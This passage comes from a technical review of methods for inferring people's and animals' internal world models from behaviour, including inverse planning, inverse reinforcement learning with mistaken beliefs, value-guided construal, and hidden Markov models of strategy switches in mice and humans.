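| Very near McDonald's stores | 60% | −1.0 |
| Fairly near | 40% | −0.6 |
| Far away | 10% | −0.6 |

If Burger King's beliefs were correct, the right-hand ratio would be 2.5, but its choices give a ratio of 1. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that its beliefs are correct, but doesn't show where they are wrong. To locate the error, Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume that a firm's beliefs are correct in markets close to its rival's stores, where it has had more chance to learn. In the example, this sets Burger King's beliefs at 0.6 and 0.4 in the two nearer kinds of district. The ratio of 1 then implies that Burger King also expects McDonald's to open in 40% of the distant districts, when McDonald's opens in 10% of them.

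From the real data, Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. This conclusion depends on the exclusion restriction. If a McDonald's store also shows Burger King that a district has plenty of customers, it changes Burger King's expected profit as well as its prediction of what McDonald's will do. The extra demand Burger King expects could offset the threat of competition, and it would then ignore its rival's stores even if it predicted McDonald's correctly.

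### Following one person across contexts

To show that someone switches between world models, a researcher has to follow the same person through different contexts. Most of these studies were not designed to do this:

| Decision makers | Behaviour | Beliefs | Followed across contexts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey families | Recorded | Not measured | As households, not as individuals |
| Michigan informants | Self-reported | Interviews | Only through what they remembered |
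| Seven Michigan households | Recorded | Interviews | As households, not as individuals |
| Care-home residents | Recorded, with gaps | Not measured | By flat, but too unevenly to track changes |
| Southampton householders | Self-reported | Interviews and diagrams | Only through the situations they described |
| Tennis servers | Recorded | Can be inferred if the aim is to win | Yes, at different scores |
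| Burger chains | Recorded | Inferred with an exclusion restriction | Yes, but they are firms |

The study of seven Michigan houses provides the best check on beliefs inferred from behaviour, because the researchers could show people records of their own behaviour and ask them to explain it. But the instruments didn't identify which member of a household had acted. Tennis records avoid this problem because the server and the score are known. But testing whether a server's strategy is the best available doesn't show whether the server's beliefs change with the score.

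The burger study lets beliefs vary from one district to another, but Burger King could still have used a single world model. For example, a model in which McDonald's prefers to expand close to its existing stores gives different predictions for different districts. Burger King would be switching models if it made different predictions about the same district in different contexts.

Bill comes closer than anyone else in these studies to a documented switch between theories. He used a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' furnace, then by his own account returned to the valve theory at home. But nobody recorded his thermostat settings, and he said only that he had "probably" gone back to using the thermostat as before.

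## Fitting an internal world model to behaviour

Turning the thermostat right up to heat a cold house quickly makes sense to someone like Bill, who holds the valve theory, even though an engineer would call it a mistake. Several algorithms search for beliefs under which a person's apparent mistakes would be good choices. Researchers often test these algorithms on simulated people, because they then know which beliefs the algorithms should find.

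### Running a planner backwards

*Bayesian inverse planning* starts with a program that calculates how likely each action is for someone with given beliefs and desires. The observer runs the program for many combinations of beliefs and desires, then uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations that make the observed actions probable. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) applies this to a student looking for lunch. The student can see a Korean food truck nearby, but not a parking space behind a building, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People tend to conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and expected to find it there, although the Mexican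 truck isn't on campus that day.

Let $B_0$ be the student's first belief about the far space, $P$ what the student then sees, $B_1$ the updated belief, $D$ the student's desires, $S$ the scene and $A$ the action. For a single step,

$$\Pr(B_0, B_1, D, P, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S).$$

The first factor on the right is the planner, which uses the softmax rule and applies a small penalty to each step. The next two factors describe how the student updates a belief and what the student can see from each position. The last factor is the observer's prior.

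Different combinations of belief and desire can still explain the same behaviour. If the detour lowers a student's utility by 1, a student who is 90% sure of finding the Mexican truck and values it 2 more than the alternative will look for it, because the expected benefit is 1.8. A student who gives it a 20% chance and values it 9 more has the same expected benefit and will also look. The observer therefore has to use a prior to judge which explanation is more likely.

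Baker and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with the ratings of 16 people who watched 73 animated scenes. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers made the program assume that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and to about zero for beliefs. Making it assume that walking took no effort had a similar effect. A simple rule based only on the student's direction of movement predicted the belief ratings as well as the full program did, but predicted the desire ratings less well.

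These results show that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that either is right, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no actual beliefs to compare the interpretations with.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* adds temptation to the planner by dividing the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. Someone walking to a vegetarian café may then give in when they pass a doughnut shop, or take a longer route to avoid it. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop on two trips and took the long way to the café on another. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. Of 50 human judges, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to half to show that most people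 reason as the program does.

### Learning beliefs on tasks with known goals

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) dealt with people who are wrong about how things work, unlike the student, who knew how the campus worked but was wrong about where a truck was. They therefore had to fit the transition belief itself. Their observer first watches a person perform training tasks with known rewards and finds the transition belief that best explains the person's actions. It then uses that belief to infer what the person is trying to do in new tasks.

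Since the belief may be wrong, the algorithm uses only the states and the person's actions, not what happened after each action. It fits a separate set of values $Q_i$ for each training task $i$, and one transition belief $p$ for all the tasks, by making this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}_i} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \Big( Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[r_i(s,a,s') + \beta V_i(s')\big] \Big)^2.$$

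Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the record for task $i$, and $\pi_i$ and $V_i$ follow from $Q_i$ by the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation. The first part is small when the values make the person's actions likely. The second part, weighted by the constant $\rho$, is small when the values match those of someone who plans with the belief $p$. Together they favour a belief under which the person's actions were good choices.

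One training task isn't enough, because if the person always heads for the same target, the algorithm can attribute all their behaviour to a belief that the buttons they press lead straight there. This explanation fails when the same person heads for many targets, since one button can't lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people only confuse the buttons, so the effect a person expects from one button must be the real effect of another.

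They tested the method on simulated users moving around a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. One user was confused about the buttons in the same way everywhere, while another's confusion varied across the grid. The algorithm learned both users' beliefs more accurately with more tasks, but the second user's beliefs were much harder to learn. That user resembles a householder whose beliefs depend on context, except that here the observer could see the context, which was the user's position on the grid.

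In the simulations, standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person's beliefs are correct, failed to find the confused user's reward function. It succeeded once it was given the beliefs inferred from the training tasks. An algorithm that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method, as one would expect from the proof that rewards and beliefs trade off.

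### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a craft down gently between two flags. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between people. The unassisted rounds gave the algorithm five attempts per player at each of nine landing sites. The researchers could not write down the game's physics as a formula, so they drew 100 random settings of seven quantities, such as engine power and game speed, and had the algorithm find the settings under which the players' actions made the most sense.

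The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that their actions would have suited a slower game. When assistance was on, the computer calculated where each key press would have sent the craft in the slower game, then performed the real action that came closest to that result. This did not require any information about where the player wanted to land.

Players landed successfully far more often with assistance ($F(1,11) = 109.58$, $p < 0.0001$) and crashed far less often ($F(1,11) = 126.33$, $p < 0.0001$). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

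The fitted model was useful, but that doesn't show that the players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who knows exactly how fast the craft falls but reacts too slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help such a player just as much. The researchers assisted each player using a model fitted to previous players' rounds, then checked that the player's own rounds led to the same model. A mistake shared by everyone could come from a common false belief about physics or a common limit on reaction time.

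### Foraging without seeing the food

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) extended the approach to agents that, unlike a Lunar Lander player, can't see the whole situation, which is usually true of an animal looking for food. They simulated a forager with two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and the box's colour is an unreliable clue to whether food is inside. Walking between the boxes and pressing a button to open one both reduce the forager's total reward.

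The forager is rational but has wrong assumptions about the rates. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the forager assumes 0.2 and 0.1. If $b$ is the forager's probability that the box contains food, then without a new clue the next value is

$$b' = 0.9\,b + 0.2\,(1-b).$$

Three steps after emptying the box, the forager thinks that there is a 44% chance of food, while the true chance is 37%.

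The observer sees the colours, movements and button presses, but not $b$. The algorithm starts with a guess at the forager's assumptions and costs, and uses it to calculate how the forager's beliefs probably changed over the record. It then adjusts the assumptions and costs to fit that history better, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The mathematics is the same as for a hidden Markov model, with the forager's current belief about the food as the hidden state and the world model that produces those beliefs staying fixed throughout the record.

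The algorithm approximately recovered the forager's assumptions from 5,000 time steps. The fitted forager was too optimistic about food, but a higher penalty for pressing the button compensated for this. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second forager with the fitted values, it behaved much like the first. The trade-off between beliefs and wants therefore caused errors even though the observer knew the task's structure and had to estimate only a few numbers.

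Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to smooth movement. In their task, a "firefly" blinks once on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to where it was by judging its own speed from the texture of the ground. The observer no longer knows what the agent perceives, so the algorithm has to average over possible perceptions. Because calculating the best behaviour separately for every possible set of beliefs and wants would take too long, the researchers trained one neural network to act well across the whole range, then searched for the beliefs and wants that best explained the agent's movements. In tests on simulated agents, estimates from 500 recorded attempts closely matched the true values. Kwon and colleagues designed the method for animal experiments, which already use the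 firefly task.

### Planning with a simplified task

Reddy and colleagues suggested another reason why people might act on a wrong model. They may know how the world works but find it too complicated to plan with, and so use a simpler version. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) call such a version a *construal*. A task contains many separate causes and effects, such as bumping into a couch or moving a coffee table by pulling it, and a construal $c$ includes only some of them. Someone whose construal leaves out the couch may plan to pull the table and then trip over the couch.

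Each construal has its own transition belief, so it is a world model in the sense used here. Ho and colleagues define its value as

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the construal, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real world, and $|c|$ is the number of things the construal includes. Suppose that a driver wants to overtake. There is a car ahead, another in the passing lane and a third parked beside the road. In an invented example, a plan that considers only the car ahead is worth 2, because it risks a collision, and a plan that considers both moving cars is worth 10. Adding the parked car changes nothing. The three construals are then worth $2 - 1 = 1$, $10 - 2 = 8$ and $10 - 3 = 7$, so the driver should ignore the parked car. Ho and colleagues call the theory that people choose in this way *value-guided construal*.

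They tested it by asking people what they had noticed, which gives evidence about their world model separate from their choices. In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include in their world model. Later mazes contained obstacles that affected the best route but lay far from it. Participants had to plan before the obstacles disappeared from view, and afterwards chose which of two positions an obstacle had been in. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence. It also predicted which obstacles people looked at when they had to uncover each one with the mouse.

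People might remember an obstacle just because they saw it or moved past it. To check this, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to people doing an unrelated task, and had others follow a trail along an earlier participant's route. Value-guided construal still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for these groups' answers. They also compared it with ten other predictors, such as distance from the start. On each of nine measures, leaving it out caused the largest or second-largest drop in the accuracy of the combined predictions.

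The theory doesn't explain how people find a good construal. To calculate that an obstacle is safe to ignore, a person would first have to plan with it in mind, so ignoring it would save no effort. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people build the construal while planning. They imagine moving along a route, add an obstacle when they are about to hit it, and gradually forget the ones they have passed. In a reanalysis of the two mouse experiments, this account's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with what people uncovered, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

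The two theories made opposite predictions in a new experiment, where people judged which of five buckets a ball would fall into after bouncing off obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that didn't affect which bucket it fell into. Value-guided construal implies that people should leave these obstacles out of their mental model, but people remembered them well. Across all the obstacles tested, recall correlated at 0.84 with the newer theory's predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

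People also differ in what they notice. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025) report that an obstacle's nearest neighbours affect how aware people are of it, and that this effect varies considerably from person to person. An observer therefore can't work out someone's construal from the task alone.

### Inferring what a driver ignores

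Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, start from value-guided construal and work backwards from actions to what a person tends to notice or ignore. They add a bias for each kind of object. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might look out for ice, for example, while a driver from southern California might overlook it. The probability of construal $C$ at the start of a trip is

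$$\pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \propto \exp\Big\{\text{VOR}(s_1, C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big\},$$

where $n_i(C)$ is the number of visible objects of kind $i$ in the construal and $\lambda_i$ is the bias towards noticing them. The observer can't see the construal, so the likelihood of a trip adds up over all of them:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid \lambda) = \sum_C \pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t).$$

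This is a mixture of world models, in which the construals are the models and $\pi_\lambda$ is the gating rule. The driver keeps one construal for the whole trip, so the observer sees repeated choices made under the same model, which helps to separate the mixture. The observer also knows every candidate model in advance and has to estimate only the biases.

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on a grid called DrivingWorld. Drivers earn 100 points for reaching the goal and lose 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Hitting a parked car loses them 100 points and ends the trip. Ice has no direct penalty, but a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4 and may hit something. In one scene with two patches of ice, the best route avoids both. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice ($\lambda = -10$) crosses the first patch, and one with a strong bias ($\lambda = -100$) crosses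 both and risks hitting the parked cars.

For the recovery test, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips, five in each of 25 scenes. The algorithm recovered the biases for ice and cones well but was much less accurate for parked cars.

This follows from the formula for choosing a construal, in which adding an object changes the log-odds of using that construal by the improvement in the resulting plan, minus 1 for the extra complexity, plus the bias $\lambda$. Overlooking a cone in the road costs about 10 points, so the log-odds of noticing it are roughly $9 + \lambda$, and drivers with biases above and below −9 will tend to behave differently. Overlooking a parked car that is directly in the way turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 100, so the log-odds of noticing it are roughly $199 + \lambda$.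 Even the strongest bias in the test leaves them at 149, and every driver avoids the car. If the parked car isn't in the way, noticing it has no effect on the route. The driver's actions around the parked car therefore reveal almost nothing about the bias, whether or not it is in the way.

### Could a different reward explain the same driving?

Banerjee and colleagues also looked for a scene in which standard inverse reinforcement learning would fail. They simulated 100 trips by a driver biased against noticing ice, then fitted a model of a driver who notices everything but may enjoy driving on ice. They set all other rewards to their true values and fitted the enjoyment of ice, the noise in the choices and the discount factor. The biased driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often. The fitted driver mostly crossed only the first, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach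 the goal.

This is consistent with the proof that a suitable reward function can explain any behaviour, because the proof allows a separate reward for every action in every position, while Banerjee and colleagues allowed only a bonus for certain patches of ice. With unrestricted rewards, the standard method could match how often the driver takes each action in each position. Even then, it might miss links between actions on the same trip. A driver who has overlooked one patch of ice is more likely to be using a construal that leaves out the next, but standard inverse reinforcement learning treats the choices at the two patches as independent once the car's position is known.

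### Real roads, simulated drivers

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method in more realistic traffic using ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of vehicle movements recorded on real roads. In a simulator, a neural network drove one car while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. To simulate a construal, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the network. When the visible vehicle was a car that the network needed to pass, it drove almost as well as with a full view. When the only visible vehicle was a car behind it, the network drove straight towards its goal and crashed.

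The simulated drivers had three biases, which concerned the direction to other vehicles, the direction those vehicles were moving, and whether they were approaching. The researchers created 215 drivers and recorded 80 nine-second trips (12 minutes of driving) for each. The algorithm recovered the biases reliably, and more data did little to improve the estimates.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the algorithm with Waymo recordings of real roads and traffic, but generated the drivers' actions themselves because the recordings include only where vehicles went. They generated these actions using the same theory of attention that the algorithm is based on. The test therefore shows that the calculation works in complicated scenes if the theory is true, but not whether real drivers choose what to notice in this way.

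### What the observer has to supply

Reddy et al. and Banerjee et al. assume that the observer knows the person's reward function. This is doubtful for real drivers, because someone who drives over ice may have seen it but be in a hurry. Reddy et al. say their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but finding the right beliefs would then usually be too difficult. Inverse planning and inverse rational control do estimate what the person wants, but they rely on a task with a known structure and only a few unknown parameters.

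The observer also needs a set of candidate models that includes the right one. Reddy and colleagues searched among 100 versions of the game's physics, and Banerjee and colleagues considered only construals that leave out real objects. The second approach could represent a householder who forgets that a window is open, but not one who holds the valve theory. Removing the thermometer reading from the feedback theory gives a furnace that runs at a constant rate, not one that gives more heat at a higher setting. An observer could add the valve theory to the set, but would then have to think of Jonelle's hybrid theory too.

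Finally, these algorithms keep the world model fixed for at least a whole episode. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's transition belief never changes, and Banerjee's simulated drivers keep the same construal until the end of the trip. But Chen's experiments suggest that people add and forget obstacles as they plan. If a driver overlooks the first patch of ice, skids, and then watches for the second, the algorithm has to explain the whole trip with one construal, although the driver used two.

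## Detecting switches between models over time

A driver who skids on ice and then starts watching for more has changed models partway through a trip. To detect such changes, an observer has to allow the person's model to differ from one choice to the next. The usual tool is a hidden Markov model, which divides a record of choices into regimes and estimates how the person behaves in each. Neuroscientists have fitted hidden Markov models to hundreds of thousands of choices by mice, and to smaller sets of choices by people.

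### From evening to evening

The first part of a hidden Markov model is its *transition matrix* $A$, in which $A_{jk}$ is the probability of moving from regime $j$ to regime $k$ between consecutive choices. The transition matrix is different from a transition belief, which is about how the room responds to the dial. The second part of the model is a set of choice probabilities for each regime.

Suppose that a householder keeps the same theory of the thermostat from one cold evening to the next with probability 0.9. They choose a high setting with probability 0.7 under the valve theory and 0.1 under the feedback theory. A regime then lasts $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ evenings on average. The observer works through the record with a *forward pass*, which updates the probability $\alpha_t(k)$ of seeing all the choices so far and being in regime $k$ now:

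$$\alpha_t(k) = \pi_k(a_t) \sum_j \alpha_{t-1}(j)\, A_{jk}.$$

Dividing by the total over all regimes gives the probability of each one. If the observer starts with even odds and sees two high settings and then an ordinary one, the results are:

| Evening | Setting | Probability of valve theory before seeing it | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 2 | High | 0.8 | 0.966 |
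| 3 | Ordinary | 0.872 | 0.695 |

On the second evening, for example, the observer first allows for a switch overnight, which gives $0.875 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.1 = 0.8$, and then applies Bayes' rule to the new setting. The ordinary setting on the third evening is three times as likely under the feedback theory, but the evidence from the first two evenings outweighs this. The answer depends heavily on how long regimes last. If the householder never switched, the last figure would be 0.942, and if they picked a theory afresh every evening, it would be 0.25.

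Later choices also carry information about earlier ones. If the fourth setting is ordinary too, the probability that the valve theory was active on the third evening falls from 0.695 to 0.494, because a single switch before that evening would explain both ordinary settings. A *backward pass* from the end of the record makes these corrections. The two passes also take far less computation than checking every sequence of regimes. Three regimes and 90 choices give about $9 \times 10^{42}$ sequences, but the forward pass needs only nine products for each choice.

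Usually the observer doesn't know the transition matrix or the choice probabilities either. *Expectation-maximisation* starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first uses both passes to calculate how probable each regime was on each evening. The second re-estimates everything by weighted counting. After the first three evenings, the valve theory has probabilities of 0.942, 0.923 and 0.695, so the new estimate of how often a valve user chooses a high setting is

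$$\frac{0.942 + 0.923}{0.942 + 0.923 + 0.695} = 0.73.$$

The new transition matrix likewise comes from the expected number of moves between regimes. Repeating the two steps never makes the data less probable, but it can settle on an answer that is better only than nearby ones, so researchers start from many guesses.

### Mice that alternate between strategies

*Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) fitted such a model to 37 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to indicate whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. It received water for a correct answer, and a burst of noise and a short delay for a wrong one. In each regime, the probability of a rightward turn depended on a weighted sum of the pattern's side and contrast, a constant bias, the mouse's previous choice, and the correct side on the previous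 trial.

Trained mice make mistakes even when the pattern is easy to see. A model with three lasting regimes predicted the choices of all 37 mice better than the standard model, in which mice *lapse* at random, as if tossing a biased coin on every trial to decide whether to pay attention. The standard model is a hidden Markov model with two regimes, where the next regime never depends on the current one. In the three-regime model, the mouse followed the pattern in the "engaged" regime and mostly turned left or mostly turned right in the other two. One mouse was correct on 90% of trials when engaged, and on 60% and 58% in the biased regimes.

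The engaged regime typically lasted 24 trials and the two biased regimes 13 and 12. If the mice had instead lapsed at random on a fifth of trials, each run of lapses would have lasted 1.25 trials on average. Mice changed regime in 83% of the 2,017 90-trial sessions. The three-regime model predicted only 4.2 percentage points more choices correctly than a single-regime model, which predicted 78% correctly. But response times, which the researchers had not used to fit the model, also differed between the engaged and biased regimes in every mouse.

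Ashwood and colleagues show that lasting regimes and random lapses can produce the same curve of average choices against stimulus contrast, so an observer needs the order of the trials to tell them apart.

In *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning* (Le, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023), 21 mice faced a simpler problem. Turning a wheel to one side always earned a reward, and turning it to the other never did. The rewarded side changed without warning after each block of at least 15 trials. A mouse that changed sides after every error would be correct 93% to 96% of the time, but after 30 sessions of training the mice averaged only 62%. In 20 of the mice, performance varied more from block to block than a single strategy could explain.

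Le and colleagues let the regime change between blocks rather than between trials. Each regime had its own curve describing how soon, how sharply and how completely a mouse changed sides. Each mouse had between two and six regimes. When the researchers simulated 1,000 blocks of behaviour from an animal with three regimes, the method recovered the number of regimes, their curves and the transition matrix.

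### What sets off a switch

A fixed transition matrix gives a switch the same probability whatever has just happened. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, let it depend on recent events:

$$P(z_t = j \mid z_{t-1} = i,\, x_t) \propto \exp\{B_{ij} + w_j \cdot x_t\}.$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the basic tendency to move from regime $i$ to regime $j$, and $x_t$ includes running averages of past choices, stimuli and rewards. This is a gating rule like the householder's $g(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, c_t)$, with recent events as the context.

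The 37 mice in this study did the same wheel task, but the data included later parts of each session, when the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for 20 to 100 trials before the favoured side changed. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the behaviour with four regimes, two engaged and two biased. Past choices and stimuli predicted moves between left-leaning and right-leaning regimes, while a run of rewards predicted disengagement, perhaps because the mice had drunk enough. Switches between the four regimes could reflect changes in what a mouse wants or in what it believes. A mouse that disengages may no longer want water, while one that leans left after the pattern has mostly appeared on the left may have changed its belief about where the next one will appear.

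Other regimes may reflect alertness. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* (Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues, 2024) found three to five regimes in each of 13 mice that were sorting sounds or images. The mice were most likely to be in their accurate regime when their pupils were medium-sized. Using pupil size and movement, a computer could distinguish the accurate regime from the disengaged one 88% of the time. Such signals help an observer because they don't depend on the choices that the regime is supposed to explain. Shivering might serve the same purpose for the householder.

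### Switching in people

Ashwood and colleagues also analysed 27 people who judged which of two clouds of moving dots moved more coherently. For 24 of them, a model with two or three regimes did better than one with random lapses. In the two-regime version, people used the dots in both regimes but leaned towards a different answer in each, and they typically switched six times in a session of about 500 trials.

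The average improvement with two regimes was 0.013 bits per trial, which makes a set of 500 new trials $2^{0.013 \times 500} \approx 90$ times as probable as under random lapses. For a householder's record of 100 cold evenings, the same improvement gives a factor of only about 2.5. Everyday records are therefore likely to be too short to detect switches unless the regimes differ much more than they did here. To be confident of the fitted regimes, Ashwood and colleagues used only mice with at least 3,000 trials. A householder who made one choice per cold evening, with 100 such evenings a winter, would need about 30 winters to make that many choices.

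In *Beyond reward learning deficits*, Chen, Knep and colleagues (2025) asked 75 people with early psychosis and 68 people with no history of psychosis to choose repeatedly among three pictures. Each picture's chance of earning a point drifted over time. How many times in a row people chose the same picture suggested two rates of switching, one fast and one slow. The researchers therefore fitted a model with two regimes, an "exploit" regime in which a person repeats one picture and an "explore" regime in which they may choose any of the three.

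The two groups earned similar rewards, but people with psychosis spent 37% of the first session exploring, compared with 27% for the others. They left the exploit regime more readily, even just after a reward, but were about as quick to return to it. This difference appears in the transition matrix but not in total earnings. It doesn't show a difference in world models, because someone who believes throughout that the payoffs drift has a good reason to try the other pictures from time to time.

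### Inferring goals that switch

These regimes are rules for responding to a situation, and researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a goal behind each one. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal has several goals, each with its own reward function, and that a Markov chain determines which is active at each step. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for every goal. Their algorithm, *hierarchical inverse Q-learning*, alternates between estimating the probability of each goal at each step and solving a separate inverse reinforcement learning problem for each goal, with steps weighted by those probabilities. It assumes that the animal plans as if its current goal will never change.

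Zhu and colleagues applied the algorithm to mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations, one of which had water. For ten mice kept short of water, it found two goals, reaching the water and returning to the entrance, which the researchers called "thirsty" and "tired". The first was more common early on, and the second gradually took over. For ten mice that were not short of water, the two goals were "exploring" and "tired".

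They also studied nine mice in a reversal task, where the algorithm did not need a model of the environment. It found three regimes. In the first, the mice repeated rewarded choices and changed sides after errors (86% correct). In the second, they chose at random after an error (64% correct). In the third, they tended to change sides whether or not they had been rewarded (56% correct).

In a Markov chain, the next goal depends only on the current one. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) replace the chain with a small neural network in their *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM). The network keeps a running summary of the record and gives a probability for each goal at each step. The researchers tested PRISM on a simulated agent that grows frustrated. Each barrier the agent meets adds 0.15 to its chance of changing goals, up to 0.9, and the count of barriers returns to zero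 after a change. PRISM tracked the build-up of frustration. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted the agent's moves almost as well, but was somewhat less accurate about its goal after it gave up on the previous one.

In the labyrinth, PRISM found three goals: reaching the water, returning to the entrance and exploring. Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of robot arms that people had steered by remote control, and it divided the operators' behaviour into phases of approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making minor adjustments.

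PRISM predicted the labyrinth data better than the methods it was compared with, but its scores may overstate its accuracy because the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has fitted two goals, one favouring left and the other right, each with probability 0.9. A network that receives the turn as input can always select the matching goal, so the model would give each turn a probability of almost 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5. The scores are comparable with those of other methods only if the researchers withheld the current action from the network during testing.

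### Are the regimes world models?

Ashwood and colleagues recovered strategies, and Zhu and colleagues recovered goals. Treating either as a world model requires assuming that the animal's wants stayed the same while its behaviour changed. Le and colleagues come closest to finding a difference in world models. They trace their regimes to two kinds of learning. In one, the mouse adjusts the value of each turn after each outcome, without needing a model of the task. In the other, it works out which side is currently rewarded, which requires believing that the rewarded side can change.

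Any belief fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable reward function, so an observer can explain any set of regimes by keeping one transition belief throughout and finding a separate reward function for each regime. A good fit is therefore no evidence that wants changed. The "tired" mice, for example, may not have wanted anything different. Sheng and colleagues mention that the mice could collect water only once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that left after drinking might have been just as thirsty as before, but have learned that the port would be empty for a while. The recorded state was only the mouse's location, so the algorithm could represent its departure only as a change of goal.

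The reverse isn't true, because switching beliefs with one fixed reward function can't explain every set of regimes. Consider a problem with a single state, so that every action leads back to where the person started. Beliefs about the next state can't differ, and the value of the future is the same for every action. It cancels out of the comparison:

$$\log \frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_k(a')} = \frac{r(a) - r(a')}{\sigma}.$$

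The right-hand side doesn't depend on $k$, so every regime must have the same choice probabilities. If a householder chooses a high setting with probability 0.7 in one regime and 0.1 in the other, the log-odds are 0.85 and −2.2, and no single reward function gives both. Letting the noise $\sigma$ vary between regimes wouldn't help, because $\sigma$ can't change the sign of the log-odds. To explain the difference by beliefs, the observer has to add states, such as a warm room and a cold one, that the two theories connect to the dial differently.

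Choices with obvious consequences can help show whether a person's preferences have changed. Suppose a householder starts choosing soup over salad, with both available, whenever they seem to switch to the valve theory of thermostats. That theory can't explain the change in food choice, so at least some of their preferences have probably changed.

### An algorithm for switching beliefs

An observer who wants to recover world models could reverse the roles in hierarchical inverse Q-learning, sharing one reward function across all regimes and letting the transition belief switch. The algorithm would go as follows:

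1. Guess the reward function $r$, the beliefs $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and the transition matrix $A$.
2. For each belief, solve the soft Bellman equation to find the choice probabilities $\pi_k$.
3. Use the forward and backward passes to find $\gamma_t(k)$, the probability that model $k$ was active at choice $t$.
4. Re-estimate $A$ from the expected number of moves between regimes.
5. Adjust $r$ and all the beliefs together to increase $\sum_t \sum_k \gamma_t(k) \log \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t; r)$.
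6. Return to step 2 until the likelihood stops rising, then try other starting guesses.

The fifth step is harder than the corresponding step in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, which can estimate each goal separately. Here, the choices in every regime are evidence about the same reward function.

A search of preprints found no algorithm that combines a shared reward with several switching beliefs, although the components of one exist. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) formulates the problem of jointly estimating an agent's reward function, its belief about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Kwon and colleagues use an agent's movements to infer what it wants and what dynamics it assumes, but both papers give each agent a single belief.

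The algorithm would also need strong restrictions. In a room with three temperatures and two dial settings, two regimes give six choice probabilities, but one reward function and two transition beliefs contain 30 unknowns. The observer could limit the beliefs to a short list, such as the valve theory, the feedback theory and Jonelle's hybrid, and assume that the reward depends only on warmth and fuel. Alternatively, the observer could include some tasks with known goals, as Reddy and colleagues did.

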